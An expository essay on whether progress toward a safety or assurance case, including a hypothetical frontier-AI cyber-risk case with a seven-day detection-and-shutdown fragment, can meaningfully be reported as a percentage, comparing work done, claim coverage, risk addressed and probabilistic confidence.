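# Can progress toward an AI safety argument be expressed as a percentage?

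## What a safety argument is, and what a percentage of one could mean

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore installations, railways, aircraft and autonomous vehicles, and researchers have more recently proposed them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers security and other properties. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, publishes a standard for diagramming such arguments. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) calls for a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that the system will work as intended in a specified use and environment.

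Older methods of assurance relied on lists. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, which a manufacturer must show it has met. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that such guidelines essentially specify only the evidence, whereas an assurance case must also explain why that evidence is enough. Progress on a list is easy to express as a percentage. A manufacturer that has met 50 of the 71 objectives has met about 70% of them, but it is less clear what 70% of an argument would be.

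People still want a percentage because somebody has to plan the remaining work and tell investors or regulators how far along the safety case is. A large safety case can hold hundreds of claims and occupy several teams for years. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, reported in *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* that its safety case was "97% closed" at the end of October 2024.

How useful the percentage is depends partly on who reads it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe two audiences for a safety case: developers, who must explore every part of it, and evaluators, who decide or recommend whether to deploy the system. During development, developers can ignore missing parts or assume for now that they will turn out well, but in a final evaluation a missing part would be "catastrophic". A completion percentage therefore suits developers,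 and becomes a problem when an evaluator or executive has to base a decision on it.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

The top claim of a safety case is the conclusion that the whole case argues for. It tends to be too broad to check directly (for example, "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk"). The case therefore supports it with subclaims, and supports those with narrower subclaims, until it reaches statements that can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test result, an inspection record or an expert's judgement. A claim counts as developed once its supporting branch reaches evidence, whether or not that evidence is good enough.

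Each step from subclaims to a parent claim also needs its own defence. If a team argues that a system is safe because the team has dealt with every hazard on a list, it should also defend the claim that the list is complete. This is a sideclaim, a claim that a step in the argument is legitimate. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, relies heavily on sideclaims. They want each step to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the subclaims and the sideclaim are all true, the parent claim must be true as well. Without the sideclaim, the subclaims only suggest that the parent claim is true and leave some doubt unstated.

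A defeater is a specific doubt which, if it holds, undermines a claim, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, sort defeaters into three types. Suppose a company has run a successful drill for shutting a system down, and claims on that basis that it could do so in an emergency. Evidence that the shutdown would fail is a rebutting defeater, because it counts against the claim itself. A fault in the drill's records is an undermining defeater, because it makes the evidence less reliable. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, for instance because staff behave differently when they know they are in a drill. A developer who cannot remove a defeater may accept it, with reasons, as posing negligible risk, and it then stays in the case as a residual doubt.

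Two notations for drawing these arguments are in wide use. In the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal, and a circle refers to an item of evidence, called a solution. A parallelogram between goals describes the strategy that links them. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), developed by the British firm Adelard, has only the three elements in its name. Rushby finds that the two notations look similar apart from their shapes and the direction of their arrows, which run from a claim down to its support in GSN and from the support up to the claim in CAE. He sees a larger difference in emphasis, since CAE users write out the justification for each step at length while GSN users rely on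 the structure to convey the argument.

The choice of notation can affect a count. In an example from SCSC, the statement that engineers have identified all credible hazards appears as an assumption, which in GSN is an intentionally unsubstantiated statement, so a count of goals leaves it out. In an Assurance 2.0 case, the same statement would be a sideclaim that needs support, so a count of claims would include it. An argument can be false in either notation, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish an argument's truth.

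### The seven-day example

Part of a published safety case will serve as an example throughout. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched a case that a model is not capable enough to pose unacceptable cyber risk. They divide the top claim into two branches, one for conventional cyberattacks and one for novel attacks. For conventional attacks, a developer can test the model on representative tasks. That approach fails for novel attacks because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for novel attacks after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and keep an emergency protocol for taking the system offline.

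Barrett and colleagues expanded this branch and put time limits on it. They stress that the details are hypothetical. In slightly simplified wording, the fragment runs as follows:

- **Seven-day claim:** the developer detects a novel type of attack and takes the AI system offline within 7 days.
  - **Detection:** incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within 1 day.
  - **Revision:** the team updates the safety case within 5 days of detecting the attack.
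  - **Removal:** the developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.
  - **Sequence (a sideclaim):** the three activities follow one another without delay.

One, five and one make seven, so there is no slack, and a weekend lost between revision and removal would break the argument. That is why the sequence sideclaim has to be there. The removal claim rests on a successful test of the emergency protocol, together with a further sideclaim that the test was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach two defeaters. One, against the evidence for detection, is that novel attacks carried out without AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks. The other is evidence that decision-makers under pressure to keep the system online do not follow the shutdown protocol. (They also assign probabilities to the parts of the fragment, which become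 relevant once the question is how doubt accumulates.)

The seven-day limit connects to a claim in a neighbouring branch that an AI-enabled novel attack will not do more than $1 billion of harm in that time. The evidence given is that no past novel attack caused that much loss within seven days of being detected.

### Four meanings of "70%"

Suppose the team responsible for this fragment reports that it is 70% complete. There are at least four things it could mean.

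The percentage could mean the share of planned work done, measured in hours, money or tasks. The denominator is then the total work in the project plan, so the figure changes whenever a manager changes that total, even if the argument stays the same.

The percentage could mean claim coverage, which is the number of developed claims divided by the total number of claims. *AdvoCATE* (Denney, Pai and Pohl) describes a NASA software tool that computes this ratio. For part of the safety case for the Swift, a small unmanned aircraft, the tool counted 157 developed claims out of 220, a coverage of 0.71.

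The percentage could mean the share of the total risk that the case addresses. Here the items to count are hazards, and Denney and colleagues list measures of hazard coverage separately from measures of claim coverage. The slides of *Automated Assurance Cases Why and How* also distinguish the extent to which a case covers the hazards from how well it covers them. Even a complete count of hazards does not give the share of risk, because risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Somebody has to estimate both for each hazard before the shares mean anything, and the total omits hazards that nobody has thought of.

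Finally, the percentage could mean the probability that the top claim is true (for the fragment on its own, the seven-day claim). This is confidence in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, a person's degree of belief, not a share of anything. It also calls for a different reaction. A project with 70% of the work done and two months to go may be in good shape, but a 70% probability that a system poses no unacceptable risk leaves a 30% probability that it does.

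The four figures can differ widely at the same time. Suppose that, for the seven-day fragment, the team has budgeted 100 person-days and finished 70 of them, in which it wrote and rehearsed the revision protocol, ran the shutdown drill and timed the handovers between the two. The other 30 days are for monitoring, which nobody has started. Of the five claims listed above, revision, removal and sequence are now supported by evidence. Detection is not, so the seven-day claim that depends on it is not either. The team's analysts estimate that four-fifths of the expected harm in this part of the case would come from attacks that nobody notices in time. An assessor who knows how long past attacks went unnoticed, and sees that no monitoring is in place, gives the seven-day claim a one-in-twenty chance of being true.

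| Meaning of the figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned work done | 70 of 100 person-days | 70% |
| Claims developed | 3 of 5 claims | 60% |
| Risk addressed | one-fifth of expected harm | 20% |
| Probability that the seven-day claim is true | assessor's judgement | 5% |

Each of these figures is an honest answer to how far along the team is, and they could still differ after the planned work is finished. Suppose the team spends the remaining 30 days building the monitoring, tests it on a set of past attacks, and finds that it misses most of them. The planned work is now 100% done. Claim coverage is also 100%, because the detection branch reaches evidence, even though the evidence is bad. The share of risk addressed is 100% if "addressed" means that the case discusses the risk, but still 20% if it means that the team has reduced it. The assessor has no reason to raise the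 5%.

Confidence can also be high while completion is zero, whether completion measures work done or claims developed. A developer about to release a small model that fails every elementary security exercise may be 95% confident that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk before anyone has written a line of the safety case. Because confidence and completion can move independently, a cautious reader can't convert a completion figure into a probability by subtracting a few points for optimism.

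A claim can be true even if the argument for it fails. If monitoring took two days to catch an attack and the team revised the case in three, the detection claim would be false, but the seven-day claim could still be true. The probability that a claim is true is therefore not quite the same as the probability that the argument for it succeeds, and a safety case has to supply the argument.

### The argument for the percentage

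None of this shows that claim coverage is useless as a sign of readiness. It shows that some reasoning has to connect the share of claims finished with the state of the case as a whole. Companies that publish completion figures have little occasion to spell that reasoning out, so the version here is a reconstruction:

1. One can list the claims in a safety case, and each is plainly finished or not.
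2. Finished claims add up, so that each one brings the case nearer to being sound.
3. The claims count equally, or by weights that people know.
4. What is finished stays finished.

*Therefore the share of claims finished shows how near the case is to being sound.*

The premises correspond to the parts of a formula. Write *f* for the state of a claim, 1 if finished and 0 if not, and *w* for its weight. For a case with *n* claims the percentage is

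(*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ) ÷ (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) × 100.

Premise 1 fixes *n* and makes every *f* either 0 or 1. Premise 2 allows the terms to be added. Premise 3 supplies the weights. If every weight is 1 and "finished" means "developed", the formula reduces to claim coverage. Premise 4 prevents any *f* from going back from 1 to 0.

Each premise has some plausibility. Aurora has a procedure that seems designed to make premise 1 true. Staff agree early on a "definition of done" for each claim, and a safety case lead closes the claim only when the evidence meets that definition. Aurora's *4Q24 Shareholder Letter* also gives some support to premise 3, because it describes the company's figure as a weighted measure of completeness across all the claims.

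The seven-day fragment nonetheless casts some doubt on each of them. The sequence sideclaim is in the count only because Barrett and colleagues chose to write it down. Detection is one of five claims but, on the invented numbers, accounts for four-fifths of the risk. A successful shutdown drill closes the removal claim, but evidence that executives ignore the protocol would reopen it. The seven-day claim and the $1 billion claim beside it could both have good evidence and still not add up, because they cover different periods. The record of past losses starts when somebody detects the attack, so it leaves out any harm done before then. The seven-day limit has to start earlier because it includes the day allowed for detection.

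The word "near" in the conclusion raises a separate difficulty, because Bloomfield and Rushby treat soundness as a yes-or-no property. A case is sound when the evidence for its lowest claims crosses a threshold of credibility and every reasoning step above them has a justification that no credible doubt could overturn. A case can be nearly sound only if its distance from soundness can be measured, and the four premises would have to provide that measure.

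A defender of completion figures can make a weaker claim. Denney and colleagues, who built a tool to produce such figures, say that metrics alone are not necessarily an assessment and need a model for interpreting them. The four premises are about the simplest such model. The following sections test them in turn, starting with whether two people would count the same number of claims in the same case.

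## Counting finished claims

For a completion figure to be meaningful, two readers of the same safety case should be able to agree on how many claims it contains and how many are finished. Agreeing on which are finished looks easier, because GSN has marks for unfinished parts of an argument.

### Marks for unfinished parts

A hollow diamond attached to a goal or a strategy means that the line of argument stops there. SCSC defines an undeveloped goal as a claim "intentionally left undeveloped", so its wording is settled but its support is missing.

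A small triangle means that an element is uninstantiated, so its wording still has a blank. The author writes the blank in curly brackets, as in "Incident monitoring detects {type of attack} within 1 day", and the triangle stays until somebody fills it. Any element can carry a triangle, including context and evidence. If a claim has a blank and also lacks support, the author overlays the triangle and the mark for missing support. SCSC tells authors to fill or remove every blank before delivering the final argument, unless they deliver it as a template with the data that complete it.

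Authors add the diamond deliberately, so goals they forgot to support will not have one. These goals are also unfinished, but a tool that relied only on the diamonds would count them as finished. SCSC's review process includes a separate check for claims that have neither argument nor evidence beneath them.

The marks also don't show whether a parent claim counts as finished when one of its subclaims is unfinished. In the seven-day fragment, detection carries a diamond, but the seven-day claim above it does not, because the team has already broken that claim into subclaims. Two people can therefore read the diagram correctly and report different percentages. Someone who counts diamonds will report that 4 out of 5 claims are finished, or 80%, while someone who follows each branch down to evidence will report 3 out of 5, or 60%, because the seven-day claim depends on detection.

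In large cases, the same claim can also appear more than once. When an argument runs over several pages, SCSC's convention is to copy the last goal on one page to the top of the next. When a team divides the case into modules, a goal in one module can repeat a claim argued in another. A person who counts boxes will count these claims twice. A goal that awaits support from another module has a different mark, which can't be used together with the diamond and may stay permanently if a higher-level diagram records where the support is.

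### Claim coverage

AdvoCATE, the NASA tool, stores these marks as attributes of each element, so it can print the unfinished elements as a to-do list. An excerpt that Denney and colleagues published for the Swift aircraft includes the claim "Failure hazards during Cruise phase are mitigated" and a claim that one variable in the autopilot software holds a position in the right coordinate frame. The list is useful to a developer because it shows what each item is, but in a count these two claims are equal, even though the first covers the whole cruise phase and the second covers a single variable.

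Denney and colleagues added metrics to the tool partly in response to critics, who had complained that safety cases lack a basis for measurement and so are hard to evaluate in a repeatable way. They derived the metrics with Goal-Question-Metric, a software engineering method in which one states the purpose of a measurement, then writes questions that serve that purpose, then chooses the numbers to collect. Their goal was to determine, for the team assessing the Swift, how far the argument covered the claims made and the evidence presented. So they asked how many claims there are, how many end in evidence, and what fraction of the claims end in evidence. That fraction is claim coverage.

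In this method, a base metric is a number that comes directly from the safety case, such as the total number of claims. Coverage is a derived metric because it combines other numbers to express a property that nobody can measure directly. The method ties the arithmetic to a stated purpose, which here was already to find the extent of coverage, but it cannot show that this purpose was the right one.

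The Swift fragment is a diagram of 533 elements, including the 220 claims and 65 items of evidence. Six of the claims still have a blank to fill. An earlier, longer account, *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases* (Denney, Pai and Pohl, 2011), lets readers see where the 71% coverage comes from. A verification program proved properties of the flight software, and the team's software converted the proofs into 152 of the claims (69%). All 152 concern two software requirements, implemented in 51 lines of code.

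Of the 154 claims under those two requirements, 136 are developed. (Elsewhere in the same account the total is 152, perhaps because people wrote the two requirement claims themselves.) The rest of the fragment has 66 claims, and only 21 of those are developed.

The developed claims are also spread unevenly across the 14 hazards in the team's analysis. Failure of the avionics during descent has 149. Failure of the actuators, which move the control surfaces, has two, and the other 12 hazards have none.

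| What one counts in the Swift fragment | Finished | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 157 | 220 | 71% |
| Claims outside the two software requirements | 21 | 66 | 32% |
| Claims about hazards | 151 | 204 | 74% |
| Hazards with at least one developed claim | 2 | 14 | 14% |

Denney and colleagues report both hazard figures and say that a reader needs both. They were demonstrating a method on a slice of an unfinished case, and they say the numbers are meaningful only for that slice. They also say the figures hold only if the arguments are valid, which the metrics do not check. The AdvoCATE paper leaves for future work the interpretation models that an assessor would need.

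The definition of "coverage" needs checking, because a lower score can be better. Denney and Pai's *Automated Assurance Cases* gives an example of a generic coverage metric that divides the number of *undeveloped* claims by the total number of claims. The Swift fragment scores 29% by that formula.

### Developed is weaker than supported

SCSC's running example, a fictional factory press, shows how much it can matter that a developed claim may rest on poor evidence. One of its claims is that the press's designers have sufficiently mitigated the hazard of an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery. Two subclaims support it. The first, that a safety cage surrounds the moving parts, rests on a further claim about the design, which rests on an inspection report. The second is that the press will halt safely if anyone tampers with the cage, but SCSC's diagram supports this only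 with a note that more explanation is needed. If we follow the branches down, two of the four claims are developed, so coverage is 50%.

Suppose an engineer opens the cage once while the press is idling, sees the machine stop, and attaches the test record as evidence. The halting claim is now developed, and so is the hazard claim above it. Coverage has risen from 50% to 100%, although nobody has tested the press at working speed.

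SCSC lists a common error in building an argument, in which an author closes out a goal by pointing to evidence before explaining how the evidence bears on it. Its review process is meant to catch such errors in the later stages. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument and check that its structure is well formed. Then they ask whether it is explicit enough to follow, whether its premises are strong enough for its conclusion, and whether the evidence exists and deserves trust. Denney and colleagues suggest counting goals without evidence during the structure check. That is a sensible place for the count, and a good score means the case is ready for the harder questions that follow.

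A team can also finish a claim by weakening it. When the evidence for a claim falls short and a search finds no more, SCSC advises rewording the claim to fit the evidence, then working back up the argument to see which higher claims have to change. Suppose tests show that monitoring catches novel attacks within three days, not one. The team can change the detection claim to three days and cite the tests. Three, five and one add up to nine, so the seven-day claim has to become a nine-day claim, and it no longer matches the neighbouring claim about losses in the first seven days. This rewording is honest and improves the safety case, because the claim is now true. But coverage of the fragment rises to 100% just as its conclusion gets weaker, and the percentage doesn't reflect that change.

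One remedy is a stricter test of what counts as finished, such as Aurora's "definition of done", which requires the evidence to meet a standard agreed in advance. This makes the count more informative but less mechanical, because two competent reviewers can disagree about whether a test was good enough, though not about whether a diamond is on the diagram.

### The denominator grows

The total number of claims, treated as fixed so far, grows in practice because people build safety cases by breaking claims down. In the top-down method that SCSC describes, an author states a goal, chooses a strategy for supporting it, writes the subgoals that the strategy calls for, and repeats the process for each subgoal. Most of the claims in the finished case therefore do not exist when the work begins.

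Take the seven-day fragment with revision, removal and sequence finished, which is 3 claims out of 5. The team now works out what it would take to detect every novel attack within a day, and writes six new claims under detection:

- Monitoring covers every route by which customers reach the model.
- Activity logs arrive within an hour.
- Software flags unusual activity in the logs.
- An analyst reviews each flag on the same day.
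- Victims of an attack can report it to the developer.
- These measures together would reveal any novel attack (a sideclaim).

The logs and the reporting channel already exist and have test records, so the team can finish two of the six immediately. It has now finished 5 of 11 claims, so coverage has dropped from 60% to 45%. The team has finished two more claims and understands the hardest part of its problem much better, but a manager who sees only the percentage would conclude that the project had gone backwards.

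If a case has *D* developed claims out of *N*, and the team adds *k* new claims of which *d* are developed, coverage falls whenever *d*/*k* is smaller than *D*/*N*. New claims are therefore more likely to lower coverage when it is already high. This gives a team under pressure to show steady progress a reason to put off breaking down its most difficult claims, since a difficult claim counts only once until someone breaks it down.

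Filling in a blank can have the same effect. One uninstantiated claim in the Swift fragment is that the failure hazard of "{Subsystem X}" during descent is mitigated. If there were eight subsystems to name, that claim would become eight, and coverage of the fragment would fall from 71% to 69% before anyone did further analysis.

Denney and colleagues recognised this problem and tried to estimate its size by assuming that each of the twelve hazards without developed claims would add at least one claim. This lowers their claim-based figure for hazard coverage from 74% to 70%. They also say there is no well-defined way to know in advance how many claims a hazard will induce. The number varies widely in their own data, where the two hazards they developed have 2 and 149 developed claims. If each of the other twelve added 2 claims, coverage would be 151 out of 228, or 66%. If each added 149, it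 would be 151 out of 1,992, or about 8%.

A team could instead freeze the list of claims at some date and measure progress against that. Denney and Pai suggest something similar, tracking coverage at specific milestones. The figure then doesn't fall merely because the team has learned something, but it measures progress against an old plan. In the example above, it would stay at 60% after the team had found six more things it needed to show. Late in a project, when the team has broken down every branch and rarely finds new claims, the frozen list and the real one should nearly match, so the objection is much weaker.

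### How finely to divide a claim

A count also depends on how authors divide an argument, even if the argument and the evidence stay the same. Some of SCSC's advice on this is about readability, and following it is reasonable but changes the number of claims. If a reader would struggle to see how a safety cage makes a press acceptably safe, SCSC says the author should add intermediate goals as "stepping stones". If several items of evidence support one goal and it is unclear what each contributes, the author can give each item its own goal. But authors should not write a separate claim for every test when a general reference to the test results would do.

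The best-known example of the problem concerns averages of confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for cases in which published methods give implausible results. One of their examples starts with two subclaims, in which an assessor has 95% and 50% confidence. A method that takes the plain average gives the parent claim 72.5%. If the author then replaces the first subclaim with ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, the average becomes

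(10 × 95% + 50%) ÷ 11 = 90.9%.

The weak subclaim is as weak as it was, but ten strong neighbours now outvote it.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) consider the example contrived. They use averages only where subclaims divide a parent claim's possible problems into separate parts, such as one for each hazard. They say such an argument divides naturally, so the number of parts is unlikely to be arbitrary. Where there is some freedom in how to divide it, they expect the confidence in each part to adjust. If a team splits the evidence from one test campaign into ten smaller campaigns, each supports less confidence than the whole did, so the ten figures should not all be 95%.

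This is a fair defence of a careful average, but a much weaker one of a plain count. Suppose one of two claims is developed, so coverage is 50%. Splitting the developed claim into ten developed claims raises coverage to 10 out of 11, or 91%. Splitting the undeveloped claim into ten undeveloped claims instead lowers it to 1 out of 11, or 9%. Bloomfield and Rushby's point about smaller campaigns doesn't solve this problem, because a developed claim scores 1 whether its evidence is a whole test campaign or a tenth of one.

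Their point about natural divisions partly carries over. A list with one claim for each hazard, or one for each requirement, leaves authors little room to pad it. Below that level, the divisions depend more on method. In the Swift fragment, which nobody contrived to make a point about counting, the structure of the software proofs determined the number of claims, and 51 lines of code ended up with more than twice as many claims as the rest of the fragment.

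Bloomfield and Rushby also require developers to resolve any unfinished parts of an argument before an assessor assigns probabilities to it. Their method therefore cannot be used to measure progress, because its averages apply only to arguments that are already 100% complete by any reasonable definition.

Combining claims has the opposite effect to splitting them. AdvoCATE lets a user collapse a well-developed part of an argument into a single element to keep large diagrams readable. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (Denney and Pai, 2022) lists this kind of abstraction among the tool's features. Denney, Pai and their colleagues have used the tool on real unmanned-aircraft projects. If somebody collapsed 100 of the Swift's developed claims into one and counted only the visible claims, coverage would be 58 out of 121, or 48%.

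A team can avoid most of these swings by writing down a counting rule, such as one claim per hazard, and following it. Two people should then get the same number. The rule does not make the claims equally important, which is a question of weights.

### What kind of scale the count is

With a fixed list and an agreed rule, going from 40% to 50% finishes as many claims as going from 90% to 100%, though it is unclear whether the two steps are equal in other ways. On a list of 220 claims, each step is 22 claims, 0% means that none are finished, and 80% means that twice as many are finished as at 40%. In measurement theory, this is a ratio scale, like those for length and weight.

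Readers of a completion figure usually want to know something else, such as how much work remains or how ready the case is, and equal steps in the count need not be equal steps in those. If a team does its easy claims first, as many would, the last 22 claims will take longer than 22 from the middle. It matters a great deal whether the last few items on the Swift's to-do list are variable checks or the whole cruise phase.

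When the list can grow or the evidence can be bad, a higher percentage doesn't always mean a readier case, so the percentage isn't even an ordinal scale, which would allow unequal steps. In the earlier examples, the team that worked out its detection claim became readier as its figure fell from 60% to 45%, and the press's figure rose from 50% to 100% because of one poor test.

Comparing different safety cases is harder still. Denney and colleagues adopt a definition of a quantity as a property with "a magnitude that can be expressed as a number and a reference". For a length, the reference is a standard unit such as the metre. Claim coverage is counted in claims, which each team writes in its own way, and there is no standard claim to compare them with. A coverage of 71% for the Swift would therefore hardly be comparable to 71% for another aircraft.

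The last step also differs from the others because it includes the top claim, the one the safety case exists to establish. If a claim is finished only when everything beneath it is finished, one missing item at the bottom keeps every claim that depends on it unfinished, including the top claim. A team can therefore go from 40% to 50%, or from 80% to 90%, without finishing the top claim.

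## Arguments in which every claim must hold

When a team breaks a claim into subclaims, all of the subclaims usually have to be true for the claim to hold. This counts against the second premise of the argument for the percentage, which is that finished claims add up, so that each one brings the case nearer to being sound.

### One missing claim

Barrett and colleagues recommend building the deductive steps of a safety case from two elementary rules. The first joins the subclaims into a conjunction, a single statement that detection, revision and removal all work. The second derives the seven-day claim from that conjunction and the sideclaim that the three activities follow one another without delay. Neither rule applies when only most of the subclaims hold. Without the detection subclaim, the rules yield no seven-day claim, not even a weaker one or one with two-thirds of its support.

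Suppose a top claim rests on 20 subclaims, one for each hazard, and the team has established 19 of them. Coverage is 95%, not counting the top claim, but the top claim still has no support. Establishing the last subclaim will add five points to coverage, as each of the others did, but only that one will give the top claim support.

A safety case argues that a system is acceptably safe, not just safer than it was. A truck whose maker has dealt with every hazard except brake failure is not safe enough to drive. An unsupported claim may still be true, and a system with one open hazard is probably safer than a system with ten, but neither point is enough to show that the system is acceptably safe.

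Counting the claims established is a reasonable way to measure how close a safety case is to being sound if the team knows how to establish the rest. A case missing one claim is then closer than a case missing ten. But suppose a team has established 19 of 20 claims, and the last is that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day. Perhaps nobody knows how to show that, and the team may be no closer to deployment than a team that has established none.

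A diagram doesn't always show whether every subclaim has to hold. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that GSN leaves this to expert judgement. The same arrows can connect a goal to subgoals that must all be true or to alternatives, any one of which would be enough.

### Strong claims can hide a weak one

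One possible fix is to give each claim a degree of confidence, instead of marking it finished or unfinished, and then combine the figures. Graydon and Holloway show how this can go wrong. One method they examined, by Ayoub and colleagues, scores how sufficient the evidence is for each claim and averages the scores across a list of hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an invented system with 21 hazards. Mathematical proofs about the design support the claims about the first 20 hazards, which score 0.8 each. Testing and fault analysis support the claim about the last hazard, which scores 0.815. The top claim therefore scores 0.801.

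They then made the evidence worse. In one variant, somebody has entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it should. The score for that hazard drops from 0.8 to 0.05, but the top claim's score only drops to 0.765. In another variant, operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the safety limit allows. The score for that hazard drops from 0.815 to 0.326, but the top claim still scores 0.777. All these arguments are acceptable by the standard that Ayoub and colleagues seem to use, which compares sufficiency with uncertainty.

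Graydon and Holloway accept that a team may have good reason to go ahead after a bad result. A tester may have misread a requirement, for example, or fixing a small flaw might introduce a worse one. But somebody should find out the cause first, and an analyst can use a high average as an excuse not to investigate.

(A further variant, which merges the first 19 hazards into one, again shows that an average depends on how finely authors divide a claim. The 0.079 they report for the top claim looks like a slip, because it comes from dividing the sum of three scores by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555.)

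Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples are not a problem for their method, because they check the logic before they calculate anything. No assessor would have judged the weak subclaim true, so its parent would be false or unsupported, and the assessment would stop until somebody corrected the case. This is a good defence of Assurance 2.0, but it doesn't help a completion percentage, because a half-finished case cannot pass the logic check that comes before the average.

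Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the logical check also cannot express that an assessor is less certain of one claim than of another. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of 20 claims and accepts them all. Coverage is then 100%, even on a strict definition of "finished", but if the claims are independent, the probability that all 20 are true is about 36%.

### How small doubts combine

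The 36% comes from the rule for the probability of a conjunction. For two claims A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A is true).

If learning that A is true would not change anyone's confidence in B, the claims are independent and the last term is simply P(B). Repeating the step for *n* independent claims with confidences *c*₁ to *c*ₙ gives the product rule:

confidence that all are true = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

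For 20 claims at 0.95, this is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36.

Independence is a strong assumption when the same people, tools and budget lie behind several claims. A second rule does without it. Call 1 − *c* the doubt in a claim, and write it *d*. A conjunction fails if at least one of its claims is false. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate doubts, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

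confidence that all are true ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ),

or 0 if the right-hand side is negative. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the sum of doubts. The bound is exact when no two of the claims could be false together. (Barrett and colleagues give the condition as independence, but independent doubts can overlap.) For the 20 claims, the doubts add up to exactly 1, so the lower bound is 0.

A conjunction also has an upper limit, because it can't be more probable than its least probable member. *Position* (2026), a paper about how to report evaluation scores for AI models, calls this the weakest-link principle. It recommends the minimum as the default for safety-critical evaluation and criticises averaging scores without saying so. It describes the minimum as the conservative choice, which is true compared with an average. But for claims that must all hold, the minimum is the most optimistic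 figure the probabilities allow. The 20 claims reach 95% together only if a single cause would make all of them false.

Multiplying the probabilities of claims has had some success where researchers could check the results. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that an AI agent completed its task, using a tree of claims modelled on a safety case. A language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into subclaims that must all be true, and estimates the probability of each from the record of what the agent did. The method then multiplies these probabilities. On 2,094 attempts across three benchmarks, the products matched the real outcomes better than the single probability a model gave when asked directly. However, the benchmarks showed whether each attempt had succeeded, and their success rates ranged from 39% to 73%. A safety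 case usually has to argue for a probability much closer to 100%, and its authors may wait years for an outcome to compare it with.

### The seven-day fragment in numbers

Barrett and colleagues assign hypothetical probabilities to the seven-day fragment. Each of its three main subclaims rests on an item of evidence and on a sideclaim about that evidence. For removal, the sideclaim is that the shutdown drill was representative of real conditions. Multiplying the two figures gives the confidence in each subclaim:

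| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the confidences in the three subclaims gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 0.22. The sequence sideclaim has a confidence of 0.8, which lowers the confidence in the seven-day claim to about 0.17. The one-in-twenty chance in the earlier example was for a team that had not yet built any monitoring. All three subclaims count as developed because each reaches evidence.

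Adding up the doubts gives a harsher result. The seven doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is 0. These figures alone cannot rule out that something in the argument always fails, though they don't show that the seven-day claim is false. The upper bound is 0.6, the lowest of the seven confidences, so the figures are consistent with anything from 0 to 0.6 until somebody works out how the doubts are related.

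Bloomfield and Rushby later went back to this example and argued that the product is exact here, not an approximation. Revision matters only once the developer has detected an attack, and removal only once the team has revised the case. The right calculation is therefore a chain:

P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(removal, given detection and revision).

They say the subclaims are already worded in this form. One, for example, describes a revision "within five days of a novel cyber attack being detected". The three confidences can therefore be used in the chain unchanged, which again gives 0.22 before the sequence sideclaim is included.

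This settles which formula to use, but the inputs may not fit it. An assessor has to estimate removal after the company has detected an attack and revised its safety case, and might give a different figure than for removal in general. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget and staff may serve all three activities, and that a quick revision leaves more time to take the system offline.

Multiplying the confidences also makes the value of improving one claim depend on the state of all the others, so no fixed number of points per claim can represent it. Making revision certain would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.22, whereas making detection certain instead would raise it to 0.36. If confidence in detection were 0, perfecting every other claim would still leave confidence in the seven-day claim at 0.

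### What 95% confidence requires

Barrett and colleagues also ran the calculation backwards, asking how confident an assessor must be in each part of the fragment to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim. Seven components need a probability: three judgements about evidence, the three sideclaims attached to them, and the sequence sideclaim. None can be below 95%, and if one is at exactly 95%, the other six must be certain. The least demanding arrangement gives all seven the same confidence, *p*.

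With the product rule, *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927. With the sum of doubts, 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9929. Either way, the assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. The two rules nearly agree because small doubts rarely coincide, so the overlap that the sum counts twice is tiny.

Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely hard to reach for judgements such as whether executives will follow a shutdown protocol under pressure. The fragment is also a small part of a larger case. If that case had 200 independent components that all had to hold, each would need about 99.97%.

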